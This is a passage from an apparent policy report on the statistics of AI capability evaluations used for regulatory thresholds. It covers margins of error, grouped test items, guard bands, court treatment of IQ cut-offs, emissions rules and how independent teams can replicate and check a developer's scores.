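In an intermediate case, a regulator keeps a private bank of N questions and draws n of them for each test. The item term is then (A/n) × (1 − n/N), which falls to zero if the test uses the whole bank. With 200 questions drawn from a bank of 1,000, ten prompts and five runs, the standard error of the chemistry model's estimated score on the whole bank would be 2.6 points.

If a rule fixed the prompt as well, B and C would also drop out, and the standard error for one run would be the 1.9 points of a simple retest. The score would be more precise only because the rule had narrowed its meaning to performance under one wording. Jo and Wilson point out that most benchmarks do something like this by default, because they give each question a single wording. Nobody can estimate B or C from such a benchmark alone.

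Including A/n doesn't make a test representative. The formula treats the questions as random draws from a larger pool, but people wrote them and may have avoided topics that are hard to grade or dangerous to publish. The larger margin accounts for chance in which questions were drawn, but not for missing topics.

### Questions that come in groups

Items often share a source, such as a passage of text or a software project. If a model misunderstands the passage, it will probably get several questions wrong together, so five questions on one passage tell the evaluator less than five on separate passages. With m items per group, the item term grows by a factor called the design effect:

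design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where ρ (rho) measures how alike items in the same group are, from 0 for no more alike than any others to 1 for identical. Suppose the 200 chemistry questions come in 40 groups of five and ρ is 0.3. The factor is 2.2, and the standard error with ten prompts and five runs rises from 2.8 points to 4.1.

Miller found in 2024 that allowing for groups of related questions tripled the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages. The standard error nearly doubled on a maths test that puts the same questions in several languages, but rose by only a tenth on another reading test.

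Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect by repeatedly drawing test sets from GSM-Symbolic, a collection of school maths problems made by filling templates with different names and numbers. A small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. The usual interval was about as wide in both designs, so it contained the true score 99% of the time in the first and 51% in the second.

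Tasks from the same software project are less alike than items from the same template. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 projects, and for a typical system only about 3% of the variation in outcomes lies between projects. Qiu found that 40 tasks drawn at random gave a standard deviation of 7.1 points, while 20 from each of two projects gave 9.0. The 40 tasks from two projects were about as precise as 26 random ones.

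Miller's correction estimates ρ, the similarity within groups, from the test itself, which works with hundreds of groups but leaves too little data when there are very few. When Qiu resampled whole projects from a test with only two, the 95% interval contained the true score just 53% of the time. Results from earlier models on the same benchmark are a better source for ρ. Ten earlier systems were enough to predict the extra variation for a typical new system within 3%, provided the tasks came from at least two projects, though the error was larger for individual systems.

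### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose the reference model scores 60% on the chemistry test and a new model scores 64%, with one prompt and one run each. If the evaluator has only the two scores, the standard error of the difference is √(3.46² + 3.39²), or 4.8 points, and the 95% interval runs from −5.5 to +13.5.

The marks on individual questions tell more.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
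|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model right | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Reference model wrong | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 128 | 72 | 200 |

The models got the same mark on 168 questions, so the whole difference comes from the other 32. A paired comparison scores each question as the new model's mark minus the reference model's, which gives 1, 0 or −1, and then takes the standard error of those 200 numbers. Miller's formula gives the same result from the two separate errors:

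standard error of the difference = √( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂ ),

where r is the correlation between the two models' marks, here 0.66. The result is 2.8 points, and the interval shrinks to −1.5 to +9.5. Without pairing, the evaluator would need about 600 questions per model to be as precise. The gain depends on the models finding the same questions hard, and if they don't, r is close to zero and pairing gains little.

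The evaluator can also apply the crossed design to the difference between two models' scores. Both models answer every question under every prompt, and the four variances then describe how the gap between their scores changes. Prompts add to B only if they affect the two models differently. Romanou and colleagues found that prompt changes often reorder models, so a provider comparing models under the Code of Practice still needs several prompts.

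### Small tests

The usual 95% interval assumes that the average of many marks follows a normal distribution, but tests of dangerous capabilities may have only a few dozen tasks. If a model fails all 20 tasks in a test, the binomial standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which would imply certainty that the model can never succeed.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small tests of models whose true scores they knew. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, the result that justifies the normal distribution.) With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true score 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did worse. They recommend the Wilson interval, which for a score p on n items is

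[ p + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96.

| Result | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16% |
| 2 of 20 | −3% to 23% | 3% to 30% |
| 30 of 30 | 100% to 100% | 89% to 100% |

So a model that fails all 20 tasks might still succeed on about one in six tasks of that kind.

Their other recommendation is a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every true score from 0 to 100% as equally likely and then updates on the results. For 30 right answers out of 30, it also gives a lower limit of 89%. The simulations drew true scores evenly from the same range, which favours this method. When Bowyer and colleagues deliberately violated the assumption of equally likely scores, the Bayesian interval still generally did no worse than the usual interval.

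On small tests, Miller's correction for grouped questions gave intervals that were too narrow, and so did the usual interval for paired comparisons. Only Bayesian models that included the grouping or pairing came close to 95% coverage.

The Wilson interval accounts only for variation from sampling independent items, so it leaves out variation from prompts and graders. To include it, survey statisticians convert the total variance into an effective number of items, which is p(1 − p) divided by the variance of the mean. For the chemistry model with one prompt and one run, that is 0.24/0.0021, or 114 questions instead of 200. Using 114 as n in the Wilson formula gives an approximate interval that includes variation from the prompt.

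When a test has too few items of the right difficulty, the margin of error can be wide, as in METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In May 2026, METR put the model's time horizon at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

METR's 228 tasks would be plenty for an ordinary average. But METR has to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and short tasks that the model almost always completes add little to that estimate. Stanford AIMS Lab calculates the information a test item provides about a model's ability as P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of solving it. An item that the model has a 50% chance of solving provides 0.25, and one that it has a 95% chance of solving provides less than 0.05.

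If a model solved three of the five tasks that are meant to take 16 hours or more, the Wilson interval for its success rate would run from 23% to 88%. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it reported the estimate as a minimum. To narrow the interval much, METR would need more long tasks rather than more runs of these five, and each new task would take a skilled person at least two working days.

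## How reliable a score must be to trigger an obligation

A law could require any test used to trigger a legal duty to reach a minimum reliability coefficient. This coefficient is the share of the variation among scores that reflects real differences between models. The requirement would not limit how often a test puts a model on the wrong side of a threshold, which is the error that matters to developers and regulators. It would be a short rule, though, and psychologists have used similar minimums for decades.

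### Why a minimum coefficient doesn't work

The customary reliability thresholds come mostly from the psychologist Jum Nunnally. In the 1978 edition of his textbook *Psychometric Theory*, he accepted 0.70 in the early stages of research and 0.80 for most basic research. For scores used to make important decisions about a particular person, he wanted at least 0.90 and preferably 0.95.

Caban proposes similar steps for tests of AI agents, with minimums of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety, bias and risk, and 0.80 for compliance decisions. These minimums are for agreement among graders, so a legislator can't simply transfer them to a capability score. Caban considers it an error to calculate an agreement coefficient from repeated runs of one model, because there is no second rater, and he found this error in four of the 55 papers he surveyed. He also admits that his separate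 minimum of 0.70 for agreement between tests with simulated users and tests with real people is a round-number convention.

For capability scores, the coefficient is

reliability = σ² / (σ² + SE²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the models' true scores and SE is the standard error of one model's score. Suppose a rule names the 200 chemistry questions, so the items count as fixed. In the previous section's example, one run with one prompt had a standard error of 3.74 points, and ten prompts with five runs each had 1.06 (3.7 and 1.1 after rounding).

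If the tested models' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the single run has a reliability of 225/(225 + 14), or 0.94, which meets Nunnally's strictest minimum. If the standard deviation is 3 points, the reliability is 9/(9 + 14), or 0.39, which is below all of Nunnally's minimums. The error variance is 14 in both cases, so each model's score is equally uncertain.

The table turns this around and shows the largest standard error that each minimum would allow.

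| Minimum coefficient | Models differ a lot (σ = 15) | Models are similar (σ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 9.8 points | 2.0 points |
| 0.80 | 7.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 0.90 | 5.0 points | 1.0 point |

Whoever calculates the reliability coefficient also chooses which models to include, and adding a few old, weak models would raise it without making any score more accurate. The models close to a threshold for dangerous capabilities will probably be a few leading ones with similar scores, and even a good test can have a low coefficient for that group.

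### Error at the threshold

Exam designers use two other measures when a score decides whether someone passes. Classification accuracy is the probability that a test puts someone on the same side of the threshold as their true score. Classification consistency is the probability that two separate tests put them on the same side.

Suppose the threshold on the chemistry test is 60% and errors follow a normal distribution. The table gives both measures for models with different true scores.

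| True score | Accuracy, SE 3.74 | Consistency, SE 3.74 | Accuracy, SE 1.06 | Consistency, SE 1.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 55% | 91% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 57% | 79% | 67% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| 59% | 61% | 52% | 83% | 71% |
| 60% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With the larger error, a model whose true score is 57% falsely triggers the obligation 21% of the time. If the developer and the regulator each test it once, with different prompts, they will reach opposite conclusions a third of the time, even if neither makes a mistake. With the smaller error, the false trigger rate falls to about 0.2%.

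Better measurement narrows the range of true scores for which the result is doubtful, but a model whose true score is exactly at the threshold is always equally likely to score above or below it. So no test is reliable enough for every model, and a rule has to specify how far a model's true score must be from the threshold before the test is expected to classify it correctly.

Like the reliability coefficient, averages over many models can hide the risk of misclassifying models near the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60%, and 18 of 20 models are far below it while two have a true score of 57%. A single run classifies the models correctly 98% of the time on average, but each of those two still has a one-in-five chance of a false trigger. American testing standards therefore ask exam designers to report the standard error near each cut score, as well as the share of test-takers who would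 be classified the same way if they took the exam again.

### Acting below the threshold

A regulator who worries more about missed triggers can impose the obligation at a score somewhat below the threshold. The gap is a guard band. To miss a model that is exactly at the threshold only 5% of the time, the regulator has to act from

threshold − 1.645 × SE,

which is 53.8% for the single run and 58.3% for the larger design. Models truly above 60% will escape even less often.

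The wide band triggers the obligation for many models that are below the threshold. A model with a true score of 57% gets the obligation 80% of the time, and one with a true score of 50% gets it 15% of the time. If 20 models with a true score of 50% were released in a year, about three would face duties meant for much stronger models. With the narrow band, a model at 57% gets the obligation 12% of the time, and one at 50% almost never does.

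The calculation has to use the full standard error, including the error from the choice of prompt. If the evaluator only reran one prompt, found a standard error of 1.9 points and set the line at 56.9%, a model truly at 60% would score below the line about 21% of the time instead of 5%.

A guard band allows only for chance errors. Suppose weak prompts or a tight limit on steps lower the score by five points on every run, so that a model truly at 60% averages 55%. The single run, with its wide band, then misses the model 38% of the time. The precise test, with its narrow band, misses it 99.9% of the time because it reliably returns a score that is too low. If experts think their elicitation could have missed five points, the line has to move down by another five, to 53.3% for the precise test.

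### Who bears the error

The table compares four decision rules for the single run, with its standard error of 3.74 points.

| Rule | Obligation applies | Model truly at 57% gets it | Model truly at 63% escapes it | Who bears most of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cut-off | From 60% | 21% | 21% | Both sides equally |
| Guard band for safety | From 53.8% | 80% | 0.7% | The developer |
| Guard band for the developer | From 66.2% | 0.7% | 80% | The public |
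| Retest zone | From 66.2%, or from 58.3% on a precise retest if the first score was between 53.8% and 66.2% | 10% | 0.7% | The developer, mostly through the cost of retesting |

A guard band for the developer rewards poor measurement. A developer whose model is truly at 63% escapes the obligation 80% of the time with the single run and only 12% of the time with the larger design, so it has no reason to pay for the larger one. With a guard band for safety, a developer whose model is truly below the threshold benefits from measuring it precisely.

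The retest zone looks best in the table because only doubtful cases get the 10,000-answer retest. A model with a true score of 50% needs that retest 15% of the time, so testing it takes about 1,700 answers on average. But a model exactly at the threshold can avoid the duty at either stage, which raises its total chance of avoiding it to about 9.5%. To keep the total near 5%, the regulator has to limit the chance to about 2.5% at each stage.

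The rule must also set the number of retests. If a developer may run the test three times and submit the lowest score, a model whose true score is 63% will score below a plain cut-off of 60% about half the time. If the developer must submit the average of the three scores instead, the model will score below the cut-off about 8% of the time.

A fifth approach is to require several kinds of evidence. How the rule combines them matters as much as what they are. Suppose a model is truly at 57% on three independent tests, each with a threshold of 60% and the larger error. If one crossing is enough to trigger the obligation, the false trigger rate is 51%. If all three tests must be crossed, the rate falls to 1%, but the rule then misses a model truly at 63% on each test 51% of the time.

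Counting how often a score crosses the threshold mostly trades false triggers for missed ones, or the reverse. Evidence that doesn't share the test's weaknesses is more useful, such as a supervised trial in which people attempt a harmless version of the dangerous task with the model's help. Such a trial will have its own errors, but a missing "Answer" line is unlikely to cause them.

### How precise the test has to be

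The two error rates together determine the precision a rule needs. If the test may miss a model at the threshold at most 5% of the time, and may wrongly catch a model d points below the threshold at most 5% of the time, then

SE ≤ d / 3.29,

because the acting line has to be 1.645 standard errors from each of the two scores. The single run can therefore tell apart only models that are about 12 points apart, while the larger design can separate models 3.5 points apart.

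The table applies this to the invented chemistry model, with fixed items and one run per prompt.

| Distance below the threshold at which a model should be safe from a false trigger | Standard error needed | Prompts needed | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 3.0 | 2 | 400 |
| 5 points | 1.5 | 7 | 1,400 |
| 3 points | 0.9 | 17 | 3,400 |
| 1 point | 0.3 | 152 | 30,400 |

A distance of five points looks feasible for a question-and-answer test. These figures assume the evaluator knows the standard error. If it is estimated from only a few prompts, the multiplier has to be larger than 1.645, for instance 1.83 with ten prompts.

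The requirement is harder to meet if the 200 questions represent a wider field of chemistry, as they usually will. The choice of questions alone then contributes a standard error of 2.6 points, so d cannot fall below 8.7 points however many prompts are used. Reducing d to five points would require more than 600 questions, even with unlimited prompts. Tests of long agent tasks may have only 30 tasks, so a rule that depends on them needs either a wide doubtful zone or other evidence.

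### Fairness and the cost of a missed danger

The choice of 5% needs a reason. Decision theory supplies a simple one. Let F be the cost of a false trigger and M the cost of a missed one. Imposing the obligation is the better choice when the probability that the model is at or above the threshold exceeds

F / (F + M).

If a missed trigger is 19 times as bad as a false one, that probability is 1/20, or 5%. If all true scores were equally likely before the test, this gives the same line as the guard band, 53.8%. If both errors are equally bad, the plain cut-off is right. If a missed trigger is 100 times as bad, the line drops to about 51.3%.

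The case for a high M is that the damage from a biological or cyber attack falls on people who had no part in the developer's decision, and that some releases are irreversible. A company can't recall model parameters after releasing them for anyone to download. A false trigger is usually reversible, because the developer can commission a better test and have the obligation lifted.

False triggers also do harm. A small company may not be able to afford an outside evaluation, and it can lose its market because of a delay. If obligations often fall on harmless models, developers and officials may stop taking the rules seriously. It is also unfair to treat two equally capable models differently because one was tested with an awkward prompt.

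Another reason for caution about wide guard bands is that the formula treats all missed triggers as equally harmful, though a model truly at 60.5% is hardly more dangerous than one at 59.5%. Most missed triggers involve models close to the threshold. Even with the single run and a plain cut-off, a model truly at 70% is missed only 0.4% of the time. If danger rises gradually with the score, a plain cut-off already catches the models that matter most. This reasoning fails if the score is biased or if danger jumps at some level of ability, for instance where a model becomes able to complete every step of an attack.

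The threshold itself is uncertain, and no standard error measures that uncertainty. In James and Stone's *Standard Setting, Cut-Scores, and Incorrect Decisions*, an exchange about pass marks in exams, Stone argues that setting a pass mark is an evaluative decision that measurement only assists. In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) examined when a model is capable enough to count as general-purpose under the EU AI Act. They declined to set a numerical threshold, showed how different choices change which models qualify, and argued for regular revision. Once a legislature has chosen 60%, developers plan around it, so a guard band of 1.7 points still matters even if experts could as easily have chosen 55% or 65%. If the number is wrong, it is more honest to change it than to widen the band.

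It makes sense for the rule that triggers a duty to depend on what the duty requires. A duty that mainly produces information, such as further testing or a report to a regulator, imposes little burden and is reversible, so a guard band that favors safety is reasonable. A duty that blocks a release should apply only after a precise retest, and the developer should have a chance to present other evidence. The regulator can order temporary precautions during the retest if the release would be irreversible.

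### When a developer cannot rule it out

Some developers already treat a threshold as crossed when they can't show that it wasn't. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model had reached the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model had reached it. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability without definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

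These decisions add a safety margin, or guard band, without specifying its size. In statistical terms, the model counts as below the threshold only if the upper end of its interval is below it. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55. If a hypothetical rule set the threshold at 40 hours, it would not apply to the model based on the estimate, but it would apply under a "cannot rule out" standard.

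A test with too few tasks can't show that a model is below a threshold. Suppose a rule covers models that succeed at 10% or more of the tasks in some dangerous field. A model with a 10% success rate would fail all of n independent tasks with probability 0.9ⁿ, which drops below 5% only at 29 tasks. For a 1% threshold, it takes 299 tasks. If the rule treats a model as over the 10% threshold unless the test rules that out at the 5% level, even a model that fails all 20 tasks on a 20-task test would be covered.

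When a company makes such a decision voluntarily, it bears the consequences of its own uncertainty and has some control over how much testing to do. As a legal rule, "cannot rule out" would hold developers responsible for uncertainty that the whole field shares. That is defensible if some test could clear a harmless model at a reasonable cost. If no such test exists, the rule in effect applies to all models above some general level of ability, and a compute threshold would have the same effect with less dispute.

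### What courts did with IQ scores

American courts have dealt with a test score near a legal threshold in a death penalty case. The US Constitution forbids the execution of people with intellectual disability. Florida let prisoners present further evidence of a disability only if they had scored 70 or below on an IQ test, so Freddie Lee Hall, who had scored 71, could not.

In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the US Supreme Court struck down this Florida rule by five votes to four. The majority found that Florida treated the score as conclusive when experts would consider other evidence, and that it ignored the test's standard error. At 95% confidence, a score of 71 represents a range of 66 to 76. The Court held that when a score falls within the test's margin of error, the prisoner must be able to present other evidence, such as how he copes with daily life. It did not raise the threshold or declare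 Hall disabled.

The case also shows that a test with a high reliability coefficient may not establish which side of a cutoff a person is on. The US Supreme Court quotes an average standard error of 2.16 points for one widely used IQ test, and scores in the population have a standard deviation of about 15. That gives a reliability of 0.98, well above any level Nunnally recommended, but the test still could not establish whether Hall's IQ was above or below 70.

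The Court did not say how wide the margin must be. For a score of 74 with a standard error of 2.5 points, the 95% confidence range (69 to 79) includes 70, but the 68% range (71.5 to 76.5) does not.

It also did not say how to combine several scores. The US Supreme Court took up that question in *Hamm v. Smith* (2026). Joseph Smith, a prisoner in Alabama, had scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74 on IQ tests. A federal trial court called it a close case, also considered his schooling and daily life, and found him intellectually disabled. On 21 May 2026, the Supreme Court dismissed Alabama's appeal without deciding it, over four dissents. The dismissal effectively spares Smith from execution, as the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court decision on death row IQ case will spare prisoner's life* (2026) reports, but the question of multiple scores remains open.

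The opinions in the case set out the alternatives. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, lists three methods from a psychology handbook:

- a composite score, which uses the statistics of each test and usually has a smaller standard error than any single score
- the median, if the 95% intervals of all the scores overlap
- an expert's judgement of where the scores cluster

Smith's median is 74. If the errors in his five scores were independent, with a standard error of about 3 points each, his average of 74.6 would have a margin of ±2.6 points, and 70 would fall below that range. Alito also criticizes using the lower end of the lowest score's confidence interval, because the true score is less likely to lie at the edge of an interval than near its centre.

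Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who supported the dismissal, points out that no expert at the trial had combined the scores with a formula, and that all parties agreed there was no single correct method. Specialists disagree about which way to correct several scores near 70. Alito cites research that the higher scores are more accurate, since anxiety, tiredness or lack of effort lower a score and few things raise it. An association of disability specialists told the Court that the true score may be lower than any of the measured scores.

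Much of this carries over to AI tests. A capability score is also a range, and a rule has to state the confidence level and the way to combine results in advance, or each side will pick the method that suits it. The US Supreme Court also warned in *Hall* that even a consistent score isn't conclusive, because repeated tests may share a flaw. In AI tests, that flaw can be a faulty grader. Alito's argument about higher scores fits a rule about best attainable performance, because poor elicitation lowers a score. It fits less well when the model has seen the answers in training or the evaluator reports the luckiest of many runs, because both raise the score.

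The main difference from *Hall* is that an irreversible error about dangerous capabilities would mostly harm the public rather than the party being tested. The ruling in *Hall* gave the test-taker the benefit of the doubt because a mistake could wrongly cost him his life. The same reasoning supports a guard band for safety here, although copying the outcome would give the benefit of the doubt to a developer whose score is near the threshold.

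IQ tests have published standard errors based on large samples of people, and most AI tests have nothing comparable. But an evaluator can put thousands of questions to a model without tiring it or giving it practice, so AI developers have less excuse for not reducing a large error.

### What measurement guides and car emissions add

Engineers face the same problem when they check whether a product meets a specification. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) is the main international guide to measurement uncertainty in such decisions. It distinguishes the specification limit from the acceptance limit, the measured value at which the verdict changes. The distance between them is the guard band. ISO/IEC (2012), which publishes the same guide as a standard, explains that acceptance limits can balance the consumer's risk of getting a faulty item against the producer's risk of having a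 good one rejected. The consumer's risk corresponds to a missed trigger, and the producer's risk to a false trigger.

The guard band can favour either side. With police radar, for example, it protects the driver. If a radar device has a standard error of 2% of the speed and the limit is 100 kilometres per hour, a reading has to be about 107 before the police can be 99.9% sure that the driver was speeding.

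Laboratory testing can leave an even larger gap. LabRulez's *Use of uncertainty in compliance* describes a sample with an upper limit of 2 nanograms per gram and a rule that the laboratory must be 95% sure before it reports a violation. The laboratory measured 3.3 but passed the sample because the acceptance limit was 3.6. The acceptance limit assumes a skewed distribution of errors. With a normal distribution, it would have been about 3.2 and the sample would have failed.

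The guides' most useful lesson for AI is to fix the decision rule, including the assumed distribution, before measuring. But evaluators can't calibrate an AI test the way a laboratory calibrates an instrument against a sample of known content, because no one can supply a model whose ability to help with chemical synthesis is known to be exactly 60%. The uncertainty of an AI score therefore covers the sources of error the evaluator thought to vary, and may omit a large bias that nobody has noticed.

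EU car rules show how a margin for measurement error can turn into a looser limit. Since 2017, new types of car have had to pass an emissions test on the road as well as in the laboratory. The limit for nitrogen oxides from diesel cars is 80 milligrams per kilometre. For the road test, the European Commission multiplied it by a "conformity factor" of 2.1, so a car could emit 168 milligrams per kilometre and pass. The factor allowed for error in the portable instruments, but it also gave manufacturers time to adapt. In 2020 it fell to 1.43, to cover only measurement error, and the later Euro 6e rules lowered it to 1.1.

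Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factors in court. In 2018 the EU's General Court held that the Commission had no power to loosen the limits in this way. The Court of Justice set that judgment aside in 2022 because the cities weren't entitled to sue, so it never decided whether the factors were lawful.

This rule's guard band favors the producer, so the people who breathe the air bear the error. Two features are still worth copying. The margin is a published number that applies to every manufacturer, and the Commission cut it as the instruments improved. An AI regulator could do the same by publishing the standard error it expects of a given test and lowering it over time. The regulator would have to keep any allowance for developers' convenience separate, so that nobody mistakes it for measurement error. The margin would also have to be in percentage points, because a multiplier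 would make no sense for a score that can't exceed 100%.

The car rules could also rely on a more accurate laboratory instrument to measure the portable ones' error. The closest equivalent for an AI test would be a large experiment with many prompts, scaffolds and graders, which an evaluator could compare with a smaller test. The comparison would reveal the smaller test's extra error, but not a bias that both share.

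### A negligible margin under the Code of Practice

The stricter reading of the Code of Practice's "negligible margin of error" can now be written as a formula. Let Δ be the increase in a benchmark score that would materially raise the risk, which the provider has to settle before seeing any scores. The new model passes the comparison with its reference model if

(new score − reference score) + 1.645 × SE of the difference ≤ Δ.

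With Δ set at five points, the table compares this rule with the looser reading, which treats any difference smaller than 1.645 standard errors as negligible.

| Standard error of the difference | Equally capable model passes, margin set by risk | Model five points better passes, margin set by risk | Equally capable model passes, margin set by noise | Model five points better passes, margin set by noise |
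|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| 2.8 points | 56% | 5% | 95% | 44% |
| 5.6 points | 23% | 5% | 95% | 77% |

The two readings agree when the test is precise. The paired comparison in the previous section used 200 questions and one prompt and had a standard error of 2.8 points, so a provider relying on the rule would normally need a larger test.

Precision matters even more because the rule applies to every relevant benchmark at once. With five independent benchmarks and a standard error of 1.5 points on each, an equally capable model passes all five 79% of the time. If the standard error is 2.8 points, it passes all five only 5% of the time. A provider can't solve this problem by dropping benchmarks after seeing the scores, because the new model may be more dangerous on a benchmark it drops.

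The calculation covers chance errors only. The Code's separate requirement of a "sufficiently wide safety margin" is the natural place to account for bias, such as when the provider knows the reference model better and has found better prompts for it. If uneven elicitation could hide two points of the new model's advantage, the provider should subtract two points from Δ. With Δ at three points and a standard error of 1.5, the new model would pass only if it scored no more than half a point above the reference.

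## Having the test repeated and reported so that others can check it

An evaluator can calculate a margin of error only from the scores it has. If a developer did all the testing, the margin covers only the conditions the developer thought to vary, and readers have to trust that it reported every score. When a legal duty depends on the result, a second team needs to be able to repeat the test.

### Why a developer's own repeats can't settle a disputed score

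Suppose a developer's software cuts off long answers in the chemistry test, and five runs score 55, 57, 56, 58 and 54%. The average is 56% and the standard deviation is 1.6 points, so the model seems safely below a 60% threshold. But all five runs have lost the same points, and a hundred more runs would lose them too.

The developer also has an interest in the result. It wants high scores on tests that customers read and low scores on tests that can trigger legal duties, and the same technical choices can serve either aim. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, the Chinese developer MiniMax says its model scored 23 points higher on tau-bench, a customer-service test, through the company's own interface than through the standard one. A developer would naturally advertise the score from the better interface. It could test for a dangerous capability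 through the standard one, which would look ordinary and could give a much lower score.

A developer that can reasonably choose between two prompts, two scaffolds, two token limits and two graders has 16 versions of the test to pick from. If the versions' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points, the lowest will on average be 5.3 points below the mean. In a comparison under the Code of Practice, the developer can also choose the reference model, and an older model with a high score is the most useful one.

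Even honest staff can bias a dangerous-capability score downwards. They will probably look for a bug when the score is surprisingly high, but may not when it is low, as they hoped. The bugs they fix are real, but checking only the high scores pushes the results down.

Developers can also leave out results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a team that runs three studies and publishes only the one with a positive result. When a high score triggers a legal duty, the results left out would be the high scores.

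### Fixing the protocol beforehand

Researchers in many fields limit this kind of choice by preregistering their studies, which means writing down the plan before collecting data. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators also draft the report of results and get it approved before they receive the model.

| Decision | What the protocol for the chemistry test might say |
|---|---|
| Prompts | The full text of ten prompts, whose average counts |
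| Runs | Five per prompt, all reported, with a reason for any that the evaluator discards |
| Limits | 8,000 tokens per answer, no tools |
| Refused or unreadable answers | Ask once more, then mark as wrong and report the number |
| Grader | The exact model version and rubric, checked against 100 answers marked by two experts |
| Decision rule | The duty applies from 58.3% |

The rule for refusals can decide the result. If the model answers 114 of the 200 questions correctly and refuses 24, it scores 57% when refusals count as wrong and 65% when the evaluator leaves them out. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) therefore requires researchers to choose the rule in advance. It also requires them to disclose how many prompts they tried during development. Trying fifteen prompts is not necessarily misconduct, but readers need to know about it to judge the best prompt's score.

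An evaluator testing for the best attainable performance can't fix the final prompt in advance, because finding it is part of the work, but can fix the search, including its budget, the questions used for it and the rule for choosing the winning prompt. NAAIMES suggests using two to five questions for first experiments, 70 to 80% of the questions for tuning and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score. On a test of 200 questions, the final score would then rest on 40 to 60 questions and have a standard error of 6 to 8 points. The guide calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and reversing them would make more sense near a legal threshold.

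The protocol should also say how the evaluator will interpret the result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, requires developers to state which results would have significantly changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they had registered that interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. Registering it makes it harder to change the threshold after seeing the scores.

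Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should go further and require developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests, such as that elicitation was adequate. Outside experts would review the justifications, and development would stop if they were inadequate. But Barnett and Thiergart also say that many of these assumptions can't currently be well justified, so a strict version of the rule could stop development whatever the scores were. A duty to publish the assumptions without an automatic halt would be easier to apply, and a second team could still use them to decide where to look for mistakes.

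Sometimes the protocol has a bug. If the first run shows that the grader can't parse a third of the answers, the evaluator should fix the grader, record the change and report the scores from before and after the fix.

### Repeating the test from the written protocol

The second team should start by following the protocol exactly, with its own staff and computers. This checks whether the protocol is complete and whether the developer's runs were typical. The team should then repeat the test with its own prompts, scaffold and grader, because repeating the test exactly would also repeat its faults. The Code of Practice's definition of reproducibility covers only exact repetition.

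Suppose the second team's exact copy gives 61, 63, 60, 64 and 62%, an average of 62%. If only chance separated the two teams, the standard error of the difference between their averages would be

√( s₁²/K₁ + s₂²/K₂ ),

where s is the standard deviation of a team's runs and K is the number of runs. Both teams have a standard deviation of 1.6 points over five runs, so the result is 1.0 point. With so few runs, a gap larger than about 2.3 points would be unlikely to come from chance. The actual gap is 6 points, so something differs between the set-ups that the protocol didn't fix.

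To find it, the teams can swap one part of the test at a time. Swapping graders takes the least work, because each team's grader can mark the answers the other team has stored.

| Answers from | Developer's grader | Second team's grader |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's runs | 56% | 60% |
| Second team's runs | 58% | 62% |

In this invented case, differences between the graders account for four points of the gap and differences between the answers account for two. The protocol may have named the grading model but not its version. Averaging the two teams' scores would give 59% and leave the model below the threshold without identifying the fault. It is better to use the expert-marked answers to determine which grader is right, and then address the remaining two points. If those points come from better elicitation and the rule concerns the best attainable performance, the higher score should count.

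Results from two teams can reveal a problem, but they can't show how much competent teams usually differ. A six-point gap is compatible with a standard deviation between teams of two points or of twenty. To account for this variation in its guard band, a regulator needs results from several teams on the same model, though it could collect them once and use the estimated standard deviation for later tests of the same type.

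Repeating a test within one set-up can be very misleading about whether the result would hold in another. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for rating the maturity of AI agents, has judges assign a level from a file of evidence. Agreement between ratings, measured by kappa, was 0.79 when the file stayed the same and 0.09 when it changed.

### When different bodies tested the same model

Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, published a score of 57.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, got 60% in its own run. If the test has about as many tasks as version 2.0, which has 89, the gap is only about two tasks. This is close agreement for an agent test, although differences between the set-ups might have cancelled out. Even so, if a legal duty began at 59%, only the Artificial Analysis score would trigger it.

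Epoch AI reports that independent runs also agree with developers' scores on GPQA Diamond, the set of 198 science questions. This is reassuring because the common software packages for running it use different prompts, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one of OpenAI's open models, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeating a single set-up gave a similar range.

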